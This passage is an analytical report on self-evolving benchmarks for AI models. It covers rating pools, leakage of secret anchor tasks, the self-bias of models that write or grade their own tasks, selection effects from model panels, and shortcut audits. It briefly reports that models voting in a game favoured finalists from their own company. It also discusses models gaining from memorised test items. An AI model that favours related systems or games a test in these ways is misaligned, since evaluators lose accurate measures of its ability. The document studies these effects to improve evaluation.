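GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex with 2.86. GPT-5.5 should win 48% of its games against six opponents with a skill of 1 each, but only 24% against six with a skill of 3 each. Its win rate depends on its opponents even if the model stays the same. The formula corrects for this by giving more credit for a win against strong opponents.

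A rating of 5.64 still has no meaning outside this group of models, because doubling every skill would leave all the predicted chances the same. If every model in the pool improved equally, the ratings wouldn't change, much as a constant pass rate hides progress. *General capability* observes that ratings of this kind describe only the chance of beating others. To measure progress, the organisers would have to keep some old models in the pool as anchors. Murphy removed several models during the study because of poor results, unreliable service or high costs, although their earlier games still count.

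The formula also assumes that a model's skill is the same against any opponents, but the votes contradict this. When the two finalists came from different companies, a model was 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for the one from its own company, after adjusting for how popular each company's finalists were in general. The advantage was 15.7 points for OpenAI's finalists. For Anthropic's it was 3.7 points, which could be due to chance. Adding more OpenAI models to the pool could therefore raise the ratings of those already in it. The three highest-rated models all came from OpenAI, so part of their lead may reflect which models were in the pool. Murphy acknowledges that the finding calls the rating method into question.

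Winning can't become too easy for every model at once, because each game has only one winner. But Murphy notes that the benchmark could saturate if models stopped getting better at the game and the leading ones traded wins. The ratings measure success in persuading and outlasting other language models, so they can't replace a test of whether an agent can repair a program.

### Keeping anchors secret

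Anchor tasks have to stay the same from version to version, so they have more time than other tasks to leak into training data. A leak can inflate the ratings of agents that never saw the anchors. In the earlier example, the newer agent solved 73% of the anchors and 50% of the new tasks, which put both its ability and the new tasks' difficulty at 1. If it had memorised some of the anchors and solved 88% of them, both estimates would be 2, and every other agent that attempted the new tasks would be rated too high.

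Keeping the anchors private protects them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for faults. The audits described earlier depended on access to the instructions, tests and solutions. Epoch AI shows records of models' attempts at only ten public FrontierMath questions, and the high error rate in the benchmark's first version suggests that a largely private test can contain many faults. Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its faults quickly, as SWE-bench Verified showed. But a faulty anchor does lasting damage because it affects the link between every pair of versions that includes it.

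Keeping anchor tasks secret also only partly protects them. Evaluators who test a model through its developer's online service must send that developer the tasks. If a self-evolving benchmark publishes most of its tasks, training on them may also make the secret anchors easier, just as training on half of MuSR raised scores on the other half.

Epoch AI publishes full records of models' attempts at many of its other benchmarks, but visitors must first solve a CAPTCHA meant to keep out automated programs. This reduces the risk that the records end up in training data by accident, though it won't stop a developer from copying them on purpose.

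Developers could also split the anchors into a public set and a private set. If a new model's estimated ability is much higher on the public anchors than on the private ones, and older models show no such gap, the public anchors have probably leaked. The developers could then rely on the private set and publish part of it once they have linked replacements to the same scale. However, splitting the anchors makes each set smaller, so each estimate of ability is less certain.

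Anchor agents avoid the problem of leaks, because a model trained before the new tasks existed can't have memorised them. A company may withdraw the model, but developers can guard against this by choosing one whose weights anyone can download. An anchor agent's scores will also approach zero as the tasks get harder, so developers can add a stronger one while the old one still solves a fair share of the tasks.

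## Which models gain when models write and select the questions

Linking two versions of a benchmark corrects for a rise in difficulty across all models, but it can't fully correct for a rise that affects some models more than others. This can happen when models help build the benchmark. A model that writes the tasks or grades the answers tends to have an advantage, known as self-bias. The benchmark also tends to put models on the target panel at a disadvantage, because it keeps the tasks that panel members fail.

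One model may have several of these roles. For the harder part of LiveCodeBench-Plus, the programming benchmark built with BenchEvolver, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the tasks, was on the two-member panel and was one of the eight models tested.

### Three models that benchmark themselves

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured self-bias in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for each of six directions: from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo into English, and from English into Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated all the texts. In one condition, a separate scoring program, MetricX-QE, graded the translations, so any self-bias came from writing the texts. In another, the model that had written the texts also rated each translation from 1 to 6.

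Xu and colleagues turned the scores for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged them. Let r(A, B) be model A's average rank on model B's benchmark. With three models,

self-bias of A = r(A, A) − (r(A, B) + r(A, C)) / 2

A negative value means that A ranks better on its own benchmark than on the other two. The table shows the average ranks for the four directions into English when one model both wrote the texts and graded the translations.

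| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own benchmark. Claude was well ahead on its own but last on the other two. Gemini's self-bias is 1.222 − (1.509 + 1.457)/2, or −0.261.

The formula uses the other two models' benchmarks to estimate true quality, so if those benchmarks underrate Claude, part of Claude's apparent self-bias is their error. Lower-ranked models can also show a larger self-bias, because no rank can be better than 1. Claude's self-bias could reach −0.673, but Gemini's could reach only −0.483.

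Xu and colleagues also had the models grade translations of 200 human-written texts per direction. This gives a separate figure for each role, again averaged over the four directions into English:

| Role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grading only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writing and grading | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

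They conclude that the two effects compound, because self-bias was significantly larger when a model both wrote and graded than when it only wrote. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, self-bias was larger with grading alone than with both roles. The texts were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but grading seems to matter more than writing. Benchmarks that score by running code avoid the self-bias from grading.

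Self-bias matters most when the models being compared perform similarly. When the same three models benchmarked three weaker open models on Bemba, all three benchmarks produced the same ranking.

### Why a model's texts may suit it

The proposed cause of the writing effect is a lack of variety. The instructions specified different topics, lengths and styles, but each model's texts in Aymara and Bemba still resembled its own texts on other topics more than they resembled the other models' texts. About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences. In one text, Gemini wrote the Aymara word "lurawinak" dozens of times in a row, then translated the whole string as "various other activities".

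That example is not typical. Gemini kept the repetition in 90.4% of its translations of its own broken Aymara texts, while the other two models each kept it in 94.2%, a difference of about two texts. Claude wrote no such texts, yet it had the largest self-bias when it had both roles.

The language of the texts predicts self-bias better. When the models wrote in English, self-bias with both roles was between −0.15 and 0.14 and had no consistent direction. Xu and colleagues argue that models write varied English but repeat a few patterns of their own in languages where they are weaker.

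In the main experiment, the models also wrote a reference translation for each text, which may have led them to avoid sentences they couldn't translate. Gemini's error score on Bemba was 8.49 when it wrote only the texts and 2.73 when it also wrote the references. Self-bias persisted without the references, so writing them can't be the only cause. Generators of agent tasks usually write a reference solution too and may similarly avoid tasks they can't solve, although a difficulty filter works against this.

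Xu and colleagues partly reduced self-bias by selecting the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts in Aymara and Bemba. With MetricX-QE as the grader, self-bias was −0.170 on these texts and −0.240 on the 50 most similar ones for Gemini, −0.195 and −0.296 for GPT-4.1, and 0.045 and −0.205 for Claude. When the models also graded, variety made no significant difference for GPT-4.1, and Claude's self-bias was still −0.600.

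To check whether the effect is specific to translation, the researchers had the models write and grade open-ended prompts like those on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Gemini's self-bias was −0.018 for English prompts and −0.385 for Bemba prompts, and Claude's was 0.005 for English and −0.180 for Bemba. GPT-4.1's barely changed, from −0.205 for English to −0.218 for Bemba, so poor language skills don't explain its self-bias on this task.

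### Self-bias when answers can be checked

These results may overstate the problem for agent benchmarks, because models write most agent tasks in English and widely used programming languages, and code often does the grading. But *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found self-bias on tests with fixed answers too, when seven models generated maths and general-knowledge questions.

Because the generated tests differed in difficulty, Yuan and colleagues divided each model's accuracy on its own test by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. They then subtracted the same ratio for a human-made test. The difference is the model's self-bias, which is positive when the model has an advantage on its own test. For example, if a model and the reference group both score 60% on the human-made test, but the model scores 66% on its own test while the group still averages 60%, its self-bias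 is 1.1 − 1.0 = 0.1. The average self-bias was 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in general knowledge.

They then changed one component at a time. In maths, human questions in the model's wording gave it an advantage of 0.021, questions it chose itself gave it 0.025, and human questions with its own answer key gave it 0.092, the largest effect. The pattern was the same in general knowledge. However, another model, o3-mini, stood in for the human annotators.

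Errors in an answer key help the model that wrote it, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose a key has wrong answers for 10 of 100 questions. If the model repeats 8 of these mistakes, it gains 8 points, while a model that answers those 10 questions correctly loses 10 points.

BenchEvolver avoids many such errors by running the reference solution to get the answers. But a task statement may still be ambiguous, and the model that wrote it may interpret it the same way when it later attempts the task. That model would then pass, while models with an equally reasonable interpretation would fail. BenchEvolver's comparison of independent solutions should catch some of these cases.

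### How selection works against the panel

Suppose models A and B each solve 80 of 100 tasks, with 10 failures in common. A developer who keeps only the 20 tasks that A failed gets a benchmark on which A scores 0% and B scores 50%. The two models did equally well on the full set, but the benchmark contains all of A's failures and only half of B's. If the developer had kept the tasks that B failed instead, the scores would be reversed.

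Some of A's failures may have been bad luck. Suppose A normally solves 8 of the 20 tasks three times out of four. If the developer runs A again, it should solve about 6 of those 8, raising its score from 0% to about 30% without any improvement in the model. Rerunning A therefore removes the part of its disadvantage that comes from luck, but A still trails B by about 20 points because of its lasting weaknesses.

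Lasting weaknesses had a clear effect in an early study of this problem, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). Phang, Chen and colleagues filtered four language datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, the model that determines which questions are too easy. They trained simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of each question and removed the questions that most of the classifiers answered correctly. They then tested separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

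Stronger adversaries generally made the questions harder for all but the weakest models. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of adversary. Nearly every model fell several places when a copy of it was the adversary, and none rose. The copies being tested were not used in the filtering, so chance errors in one set of answers can't explain the fall.

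Phang and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for the unstable rankings. Filtering with a strong adversary pushes scores close to chance, where a few questions can reorder the models. But that doesn't explain why models consistently fell when they were their own adversary.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured the effect for panels of several models. The study used stored results from two benchmarks, including BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and kept a task only if fewer than half of the panel solved it. In a panel of four, at most one model may solve a task for it to be kept. Model A's result therefore matters only if exactly one of the other three solves the task, which is then kept if A fails and removed if A passes. A's result can remove tasks that A solved but never tasks that it failed, so it can't raise A's score if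 the same answers are used for both selection and scoring.

On BigCodeBench, a member of an eight-model panel lost about 4.1 points on average because of this vote, while a member of a 96-model panel lost only 0.4. For panels of 4 to 96 models, the loss multiplied by the panel size stayed between about 32 and 38. If that pattern held for two-model panels like BenchEvolver's, the loss would be 16 to 19 points, but Li didn't test panels that small, and BenchEvolver uses a different acceptance rule.

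Li also selected tasks using the models' answers to one prompt format and scored their answers to another. Panel members' disadvantage was then 31–34% as large as when Li used the same answers for both selection and scoring.

Leaving a model off the panel doesn't fully protect its score if several members come from the same model family. Li compared eight-model panels with four members from one family to panels with only one. The loss was small: models from that family that had not voted scored 0.66 points lower on the tasks chosen by the first kind of panel, relative to similar models from unaffected families.

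A small panel of reference models can still produce tasks that are hard for nearly all models. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) made its 23 reasoning tasks difficult enough that two reference models scored below 70% on each. Of the other models, o3-mini exceeded 70% on only four tasks, DeepSeek R1 on three, and the rest on none. But even if tasks are hard for every model, the ranking may not be fair, since some models may lose more points than others.

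### Scores on LiveCodeBench-Plus

LiveCodeBench-Plus has 91 programming tasks. Its developers started with medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench that the panel models already solved reliably. Gemini 3 Flash wrote new versions of the medium problems for a panel of itself and GPT-5.4-mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote new versions of the hard ones for a panel of itself and GPT-5.4. This produced 35 accepted tasks from 23 medium problems and 55 from 43 hard problems.

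The developers then tested eight models, with four attempts per task. They kept an evolved task only if human reviewers rated its quality at least 3 out of 5 and the models' combined pass rate was between 0.05 and 0.75, or 2 to 24 successes in 32 attempts. The lower limit excludes tasks that may be faulty, and the upper limit excludes easy ones. This left 64 of the 90 evolved tasks, and the developers added 27 difficult problems from the original benchmark.

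*BenchEvolver* reports the following Pass@1 scores in percent. The columns for hard seeds and hard evolved tasks cover all 43 seeds and 55 evolved tasks, before the final quality and pass-rate filters.

| Model | Role for hard tasks | Hard seeds | Hard evolved tasks | Change in points | Final 91 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 97.1 | 62.3 | −34.8 | 62.6 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | None | 74.4 | 58.6 | −15.8 | 47.5 |
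| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Generator and panel | 96.5 | 56.8 | −39.7 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | None | 87.8 | 50.5 | −37.3 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Panel | 94.8 | 49.7 | −45.1 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 82.0 | 43.2 | −38.8 | 40.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | None | 83.7 | 23.2 | −60.5 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None | 79.7 | 21.7 | −58.0 | 29.6 |

Qwen-3.7-Max had the lowest score of the eight models on the seeds but the second highest on the evolved tasks. Selection could explain this, because the benchmark targeted the weaknesses of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not those of Qwen. The generator's instructions include a list of the panel's reasoning errors "to exploit", so the panel influences how tasks are written as well as which ones are kept. The developers left Claude models off the panel partly to avoid targeting weaknesses specific to Claude.

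The choice of seeds could also have contributed to Qwen's rise. The developers chose seeds that the panel had solved, which excluded many problems that were hard for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro but not those that were hard only for Qwen. This selection inflates the panel's seed scores, so part of its later drop would occur even if the new tasks were no harder.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also outside the panel, but its score fell by 60.5 points, more than any other model's. On average, the two panel members lost 42.4 points and the six other models lost 40.9. This gap should be wider if selection had a large effect on every model outside the panel.

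These averages don't rule out selection effects either, because DeepSeek may share the panel's weaknesses while Qwen doesn't. GPT-5.5 is probably the fairest comparison for the panel members, since it started from a similar score. It lost only 34.8 points, but it may be better at hard tasks.

The contrast between Qwen and DeepSeek has other possible explanations. Qwen may be better at the more advanced algorithms that the evolved tasks require. DeepSeek ran in a long-reasoning mode, and every request had a 600-second limit, so it may have timed out more often on harder tasks. With 55 tasks, a score near 58% has a standard error of up to 7 points, so Qwen's 1.8-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro could easily be due to chance, but its 35-point lead over DeepSeek is much too large for that.

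On the medium tasks, which a different model wrote and a different panel selected, Qwen had no such advantage. Its score fell by 30.7 points, from 97.8% to 67.1%, slightly more than the average fall of 26.8 points. Qwen therefore doesn't do unusually well on BenchEvolver's tasks in general. Its good result on the hard tasks could come from the model that wrote them and the panel that selected them, or from the harder algorithms.

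All eight models influenced which questions were selected, because each supplied 4 of the 32 attempts used for the pass-rate limits. This affects the eight similarly, so it should distort comparisons among them only slightly. But a model tested later, which had no part in the selection, could look somewhat better by comparison, especially if the published scores for the eight come from those same attempts.

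### An experiment that could settle it

Developers could test for selection effects by evolving the same seeds with two panels, one made up of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other of Qwen-3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both versions should start from seeds that all four models solve and use the same generator, which should not be given the panel's errors. All eight models would then make fresh attempts at both sets. If selection explains Qwen's high rank, Qwen should do worse on the tasks chosen by its own failures, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro should do better. If the ranks stay the same, real differences in ability or differences in settings are more likely explanations. Repeating the experiment with a second generator would show how much the results depend on which model writes the tasks.

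Each set would have to be larger than the existing one, because with 55 tasks in each, the difference between a model's two scores could have a standard error of 9 to 10 points, enough to hide all but a very large effect. With 300 tasks in each, the standard error would be about 4 points.

A check that takes less work could use tasks BenchEvolver has already produced. The developers could test all eight models on every valid candidate, including those that were too easy for the panel. If Qwen ranks as high on the full set as on the accepted tasks, selection probably isn't the reason for its good result.

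### Generators that fail their own tasks

Generators fail many of the tasks they write. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.5% on the seed tasks but 56.8% on the hard evolved tasks, and *BenchEvolver* reports a clear drop for every generator on its own tasks. A benchmark therefore doesn't need a generator stronger than the models it tests.

A fall in the generator's own score is weak evidence against self-bias, because self-bias is an advantage relative to other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 39.7 points, compared with an average of 41.3 for all eight models, and Gemini 3 Flash lost 20.9 on the medium tasks it had written, compared with an average of 26.8. These differences are small and have several possible causes. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also on the panel, so its failures helped determine which tasks were accepted. This disadvantage could partly cancel out an advantage from writing the tasks, and a normal-looking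 score would hide both.

### Sharing the roles among several models

Combining tasks from several generators can reduce this bias, because each model's own tasks then make up only a small part of the test. Yuan and colleagues first reduced the bias in individual questions, then simply mixed questions from different generators. The average self-bias in maths was 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. Their full method also had the generators check each other's answers and gave more weight to generators whose results agreed with the combined test. It reduced self-bias in maths from 0.121 to 0.014 and raised the correlation with scores on a human-made test from 0.79 to 0.94, but used about 30% more tokens.

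Evaluators can also leave a model's own tasks out of its score. This is possible in EvoProbe because Guo and colleagues had all eight tested models write tasks for the first round. But it can distort the comparison if some models write harder tasks than others. Suppose every model averages 3 out of 10 on the six tasks written by model A and 6 out of 10 on the other 42. Leaving out A's own tasks raises its average from 5.6 to 6, while the other models' averages stay at 5.6 because their scores still include A's tasks. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing two models only on tasks that neither of them wrote.

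When selecting questions, developers can use larger panels of models or rotate the members from round to round. In Li's results, larger panels reduced how much a model lost from its own vote, but not the additional loss caused by related models on the panel. A panel should therefore include models from different families. For a large panel, a selection rule such as "fewer than half succeed" works better than requiring every member to fail, which would collect faulty tasks.

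Rotating the selecting models spreads the disadvantage over more models but doesn't remove it from any single round. If GPT-5.4 selects the tasks for one version and Qwen for the next, GPT-5.4 may appear to improve only because it has left the panel. Developers should therefore publish each round's panel and score its members on fresh attempts.

Comparing models from inside and outside the filtering process can reveal a large filtering effect. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compares 15 models from the families used to filter its questions with three general-purpose models from other families. With only three models in the second group, however, a real difference in safety between developers could look like a filtering effect. Ranking the same models on both the accepted tasks and all valid candidates avoids this problem, because the comparison no longer depends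 on differences between developers.

Where a benchmark still needs models as graders, developers can remove one grader at a time and check whether the ranking changes. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel models' outputs are, required each reduced panel's ranking to have a rank correlation of at least 0.9 with the full panel's. Two of the three reduced panels met this standard, and the panel without Claude Opus 4.6 just missed it, at 0.89. The overall ranking can stay stable even when a grader favors one model, so *AlienBench* also compares each model's rank with and without the grader from its own provider.

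## Whether harder tasks still test the intended ability

A new version of a benchmark may test a different ability than the old one, even if all its tasks are sound and no model has an unfair advantage. For example, if a generator makes web search tasks harder by adding algebra, scores will fall, but they will be weak evidence of how well models search the web.

Several kinds of evidence help establish construct validity. Experts can judge whether solving the tasks requires the intended ability. Developers can compare models' rankings with those on an independent, human-written test. They can also check whether crude shortcuts earn high scores, and whether high scores predict good performance in real work. A self-evolving benchmark needs these checks for every version, rather than once as a static benchmark does, because the generator can change the content along with the difficulty.

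### A lookup that became a calculus problem

One GAIA question asks for the volume of a fish bag, as calculated in a University of Leicester paper about Hiccup, a fictional boy who has to feed a dragon. The agent only has to find the paper and copy one number. In the version TRACE produced after two rounds of evolution, Hiccup has 5 square metres of metal sheet to make identical, open-topped cylindrical containers, each of which may weigh at most 80 kilograms when full. The agent has to take the mass and volume of the fish from the paper and calculate how many kilograms of fish Hiccup can carry in one trip.

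The agent first needs the best shape for a container. With radius r and height h, a container holds V = πr²h and uses πr² + 2πrh of metal. For a fixed volume, the area of metal is A = πr² + 2V/r, which is smallest when its derivative is zero:

2πr − 2V/r² = 0, so r³ = V/π and h = r

The height should therefore equal the radius, and the container then uses 3πr² of metal. Larger containers hold more per square metre of metal, so each should be as large as the weight limit allows. If a cubic metre of fish weighs 1,000 kilograms, about as much as water, an 80-kilogram load takes up 0.08 cubic metres. The best radius is then about 0.29 metres, and each container needs 0.82 square metres of metal. The sheet is enough for six containers, which carry 480 kilograms in total. This ignores the weight of the metal, which the question doesn't give.

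Guo and colleagues present this task as a success that exceeded their expectations. The task changed from finding a number to building and solving a mathematical model, which they call a "capability transposition". They think such changes make a benchmark more diverse than adding one more search step would.

The objection is that the new score no longer measures web retrieval, because an agent can find the paper and still fail at the calculus. Also, any density between about 970 and 1,046 kilograms per cubic metre gives the same answer, 480 kilograms. If the paper's figures fall in that range, an agent could assume that fish are as dense as water and reach that answer without the paper.

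A change of this kind can also reverse a ranking. For example, agent A might find the right paper 90% of the time and solve such a maths problem 40% of the time, while agent B finds the paper 60% of the time and solves the problem 70% of the time. On the original question, which only requires finding the paper, A leads by 90% to 60%. If the two steps are independent, A succeeds on the evolved question 36% of the time and B 42%, so B leads even though neither agent has changed.

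Guo and colleagues make two claims that are hard to reconcile. They argue that because they kept GAIA's scoring method, they can attribute changes in scores "purely to the increase in task complexity". But they also combine the results of both rounds, arguing that a task often changes enough during evolution to count as an independent problem. If the problems are independent, a lower score may reflect a different mix of abilities as well as greater complexity.

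The best defence of the harder tasks is that GAIA is meant to test general assistants, not only web retrieval, so a task that combines a lookup with calculus and code fits its aim. This justifies individual tasks, but a benchmark also needs a sensible balance of tasks. TRACE accepts only answers that a program can check by comparing text, which probably favours calculations over open-ended research. Over many rounds, a general test could unintentionally become a maths test.

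Developers could prevent this by labelling each evolved task with the abilities it requires and reporting a score for each ability. They could also measure how much each ability contributes to failures. In the fish task, they could state the mass and volume of the fish in the question and run the agents again. If the pass rate hardly changes, retrieval caused few of the original failures.

### What six programming experts found

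BenchEvolver's tasks stay closer to their seeds, because a programming problem always becomes another programming problem. To see how the content had changed, the developers asked six competitive programming experts to review 72 LiveCodeBench problems and 207 problems evolved from them. The experts saw the problems in groups of two to four, without being told which was the seed or which model had written the others. They rated each problem from 1 to 5, estimated its rating on the programming contest website Codeforces, and listed the algorithms and data structures needed to solve it. According to *BenchEvolver*, 65% of the problems received two independent reviews.

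| Measure | Seeds | Evolved problems |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (1–5) | 1.83 | 3.21 |
| Novelty (1–5) | 2.21 | 3.10 |
| Clarity (1–5) | 4.45 | 4.83 |
| Median estimated Codeforces rating | 1125 | 2100 |
| Categories of algorithms and data structures | 19 | 30 |

The difficulty and clarity ratings are the most useful part. They come from people, so they don't depend on which models failed, and they suggest that the problems became harder without becoming vaguer. However, the blinding was imperfect because the seed is usually the easiest problem in its group, so experts could often have identified it.

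The developers also conclude that evolution made the benchmark more diverse. Almost a third of the experts' labels for the seeds were in one category, search and simulation. The evolved problems added advanced techniques, such as structures for answering questions about paths through a tree and methods for finding many words in a text at once. In 95.6% of lineages (a seed and the problems evolved from it), evolution introduced at least one new category.

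The increase from 19 to 30 categories is less impressive than it looks, because the experts reviewed 207 evolved problems but only 72 seeds. A technique that occurs in 1% of problems has a 52% chance of appearing at least once among 72 problems and an 88% chance among 207, so the larger set would probably contain more categories even if evolution had not changed the mix of techniques. The comparison within the 100 lineages (some seeds had more than one) has the same flaw, because each lineage has one seed but about two evolved problems on average. A fairer method would be to repeatedly draw 72 evolved problems at random, one descended from each seed, and count the categories in each draw.

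Sample size alone can't explain so strong a result for individual lineages, so the content very likely did broaden. Part of the reason is that BenchEvolver instructs its generator to find an algorithmic idea "clearly distinct from every entry" in a list of ideas already accepted. The new mix therefore depends on which techniques a language model can propose and which of those the target panel fails on, and nobody chose it to match what programmers need.

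Whether this is an improvement depends on which ability the benchmark is meant to test. Experts in programming contests are expected to know advanced data structures, so including them improves a contest benchmark. But many readers treat LiveCodeBench as a measure of programming in general. Most everyday software needs no special method for tree paths, so the harder version might predict skill at everyday programming less well than the easy one did.

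BenchEvolver's scientific tasks raise the same question, but the expert study didn't cover them. In one seed task, the solver writes a function that computes how strongly the parts of a quantum system are entangled, or linked in a way that classical physics doesn't allow. In the evolved task, the solver examines every pair of parts and finds the largest possible value of a different measure, which comes from a test of quantum theory. The field is the same, but the solver must now also know a second topic in physics and search over pairs. Only a physicist could judge whether the evolved task still tests the skill that the SciCode problem was chosen to test.

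Human judgements of difficulty don't always match model results, so the two are also worth comparing task by task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take people. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 such tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks hardly became more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI therefore rose much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

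Developers could plot evolved tasks in the same way. If experts consider a task easy but every model fails it, the cause could be a fault, a distraction or a real weakness of current models, and someone should check the task. Developers can't identify such tasks from pass rates alone.

### Looking for shortcuts

Experts may overlook shortcuts that avoid the intended work. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for such shortcuts in a generated benchmark. The benchmark's questions are for decision models, which choose between given options and assign each a probability. A larger system might use such a model to decide whether an agent's tool call is allowed. Code generates 7,800 questions of 13 types and computes the answers. A second program, written by someone who had not read the generator, produced the same answers to every question.

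Most questions come in pairs that differ in one decisive detail. In one pair, a product costs 476.80 Swedish kronor, and the total with shipping must be less than 500.84. A shipping fee of 24.03 brings the total to 500.83, so the answer is yes, but a fee of 24.05 brings it to 500.85, so the answer is no. The model Perplexity Decider gave "yes" a probability of 0.86 in the first case and 0.84 in the second, so it got one right and one wrong.

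The researchers first tested whether surface features reveal the answer. A simple classifier counts the words in each question, ignoring their order. It learns from some of the questions which words tend to go with which answer, then predicts the answers to the rest. If it does clearly better than chance, a model could also succeed without understanding the question. Other versions of this test use only the answer options, the length of the text or the number of lines.

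These classifiers learned almost nothing. The best accuracy was 52.7% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets 50%, and 21.3% on five-option questions, where guessing gets 20%.

But a shortcut can also skip part of the reasoning, which a word count won't detect. One type of question asks whether an agent's tool call is valid. The answer depends on both the tool's schema (the formal list of inputs it accepts) and other conditions in the text. Zhuang and colleagues found that a program checking only the schema answers 91.7% of these questions correctly.

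That figure is high enough to affect comparisons between models. The 600 questions of this type form 300 pairs, each with one valid and one invalid call. If the program never rejects a valid call, its roughly 50 errors are all invalid calls it accepted, and it gets both answers right in about 250 pairs, or 83%. The model Kev 27B scored 78.7%. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model considers the whole situation.

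An earlier version of the benchmark had more of these shortcuts. One type of question asks whether a room booking can go ahead. Among the harder bookings that should be refused, the solver could reject 60% by checking only opening hours, seats or equipment, without considering other bookings. A revised generator cut this share to 30% at the middle level and 15% at the highest. The revision changed 10 of the 13 question types.

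Requiring correct answers to both questions in a pair protects against shortcuts. A model that always answers "yes" gets half of the yes-or-no questions right but none of the pairs. Perplexity Decider gave the higher probability of "yes" to the correct member in 92.3% of 2,400 pairs, but answered both members correctly in only 74.1%. The decisive detail often shifted its probabilities in the right direction, but not enough to change its answer. Developers of evolved tasks could use the same design by changing only the fact that an agent with the intended ability should respond to, then checking whether the agent's result changes accordingly.

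Fresh questions don't remove a shortcut if they come from the same generator. Zhuang and colleagues generated 4,200 new questions from seven of their generators, and the rankings of 34 models on the old and new questions had a correlation of 0.994. This shows that the rankings are stable, which is necessary for validity but not sufficient. A self-evolving benchmark could rank models consistently for years and still measure the wrong thing, because each new set of questions contains the same shortcuts.

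Human-made tests have shortcuts too. In LLMBar, a public test for models that judge other models' answers, a rule that ignores the content picks the better answer in 73.0% of cases. The model Clef 27B does so in about 73.8%, a figure inferred from its chance-corrected score. Agreement with a human-made test is therefore useful only if that test has passed a similar audit for shortcuts.

Agent tasks need different audits because they rarely have a short list of options. Developers can remove something the task is supposed to require. If an agent still succeeds at a browsing task without web access, it has remembered the answer, guessed it or worked it out in another way. For a task with several files, developers can hide one at a time. In the fish task, removing access to the paper would have shown whether an agent could still use the possible shortcut to answer 480 kilograms.

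### Agreement with human-made tests

If evolved tasks measure the same ability as human-made ones, models should rank in a similar order on both. Published comparisons of these rankings seem to be rare for agents, but several papers report the scores needed to calculate a rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same on both tests, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Human-made test | Generated test | Models | Rank correlation |
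|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | TRACE, round 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| GAIA | TRACE, round 2 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 23 medium LiveCodeBench problems | 35 problems evolved from them | 8 | 0.78 |
| 43 hard LiveCodeBench problems | 55 problems evolved from them | 8 | 0.45 |
| 35 public test sets | *DecisionPivot*'s generated questions | 11 | 0.96 |

Only the first two rows are about agents, and four models are too few to support a conclusion. If the order on the new test were random, the correlation would still be 0.80 or higher one time in six. In round 2, the models' scores were so close that their order is mostly noise.

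With only eight models, a measured correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.96. Removing just one model, Qwen-3.7-Max, would increase the correlation from 0.45 to 0.93. That model's unusual rise on the hard evolved problems may be partly due to selection.

The human-made problems are also a poor standard here. The developers chose seeds that strong models already solved, and seven of the eight models scored above 95% on the medium seeds. Differences between such high scores are largely chance, which lowers their correlation with scores on any other test, even a valid one. Every benchmark that evolves from a saturated one has this problem, because the old version can no longer rank the best models.

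*DecisionPivot* has the strongest agreement, but the 11 models range from 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, and large models tend to beat very small ones on any test. People labelled the answers in only 21 of the 35 public test sets, and the others rely at least partly on programs or mixed sources.

Even where the public and generated questions rank models in the same order, the gaps between models can differ greatly. Perplexity Decider and JEV-27B scored 57.0 and 54.4 on the public test sets, but solved 70.1% and 44.2% of the generated groups of questions. Zhuang and colleagues take this as a sign that their questions reveal weaknesses that average scores hide. About half of the gap on the generated groups comes from stricter scoring, since the two models are only 13 points apart on individual questions. The rest could be a real weakness or a peculiarity of the generators. StartLux, the company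 behind the benchmark, also develops two of the models with the highest scores on it, so outside researchers should repeat the comparison with their own questions.

There is somewhat more evidence for questions with short answers. Yuan and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.94 with a human-made maths test when they combined questions from several generators. But a maths question requires no browsing, tools or recovery from errors, so this result doesn't apply to agents.

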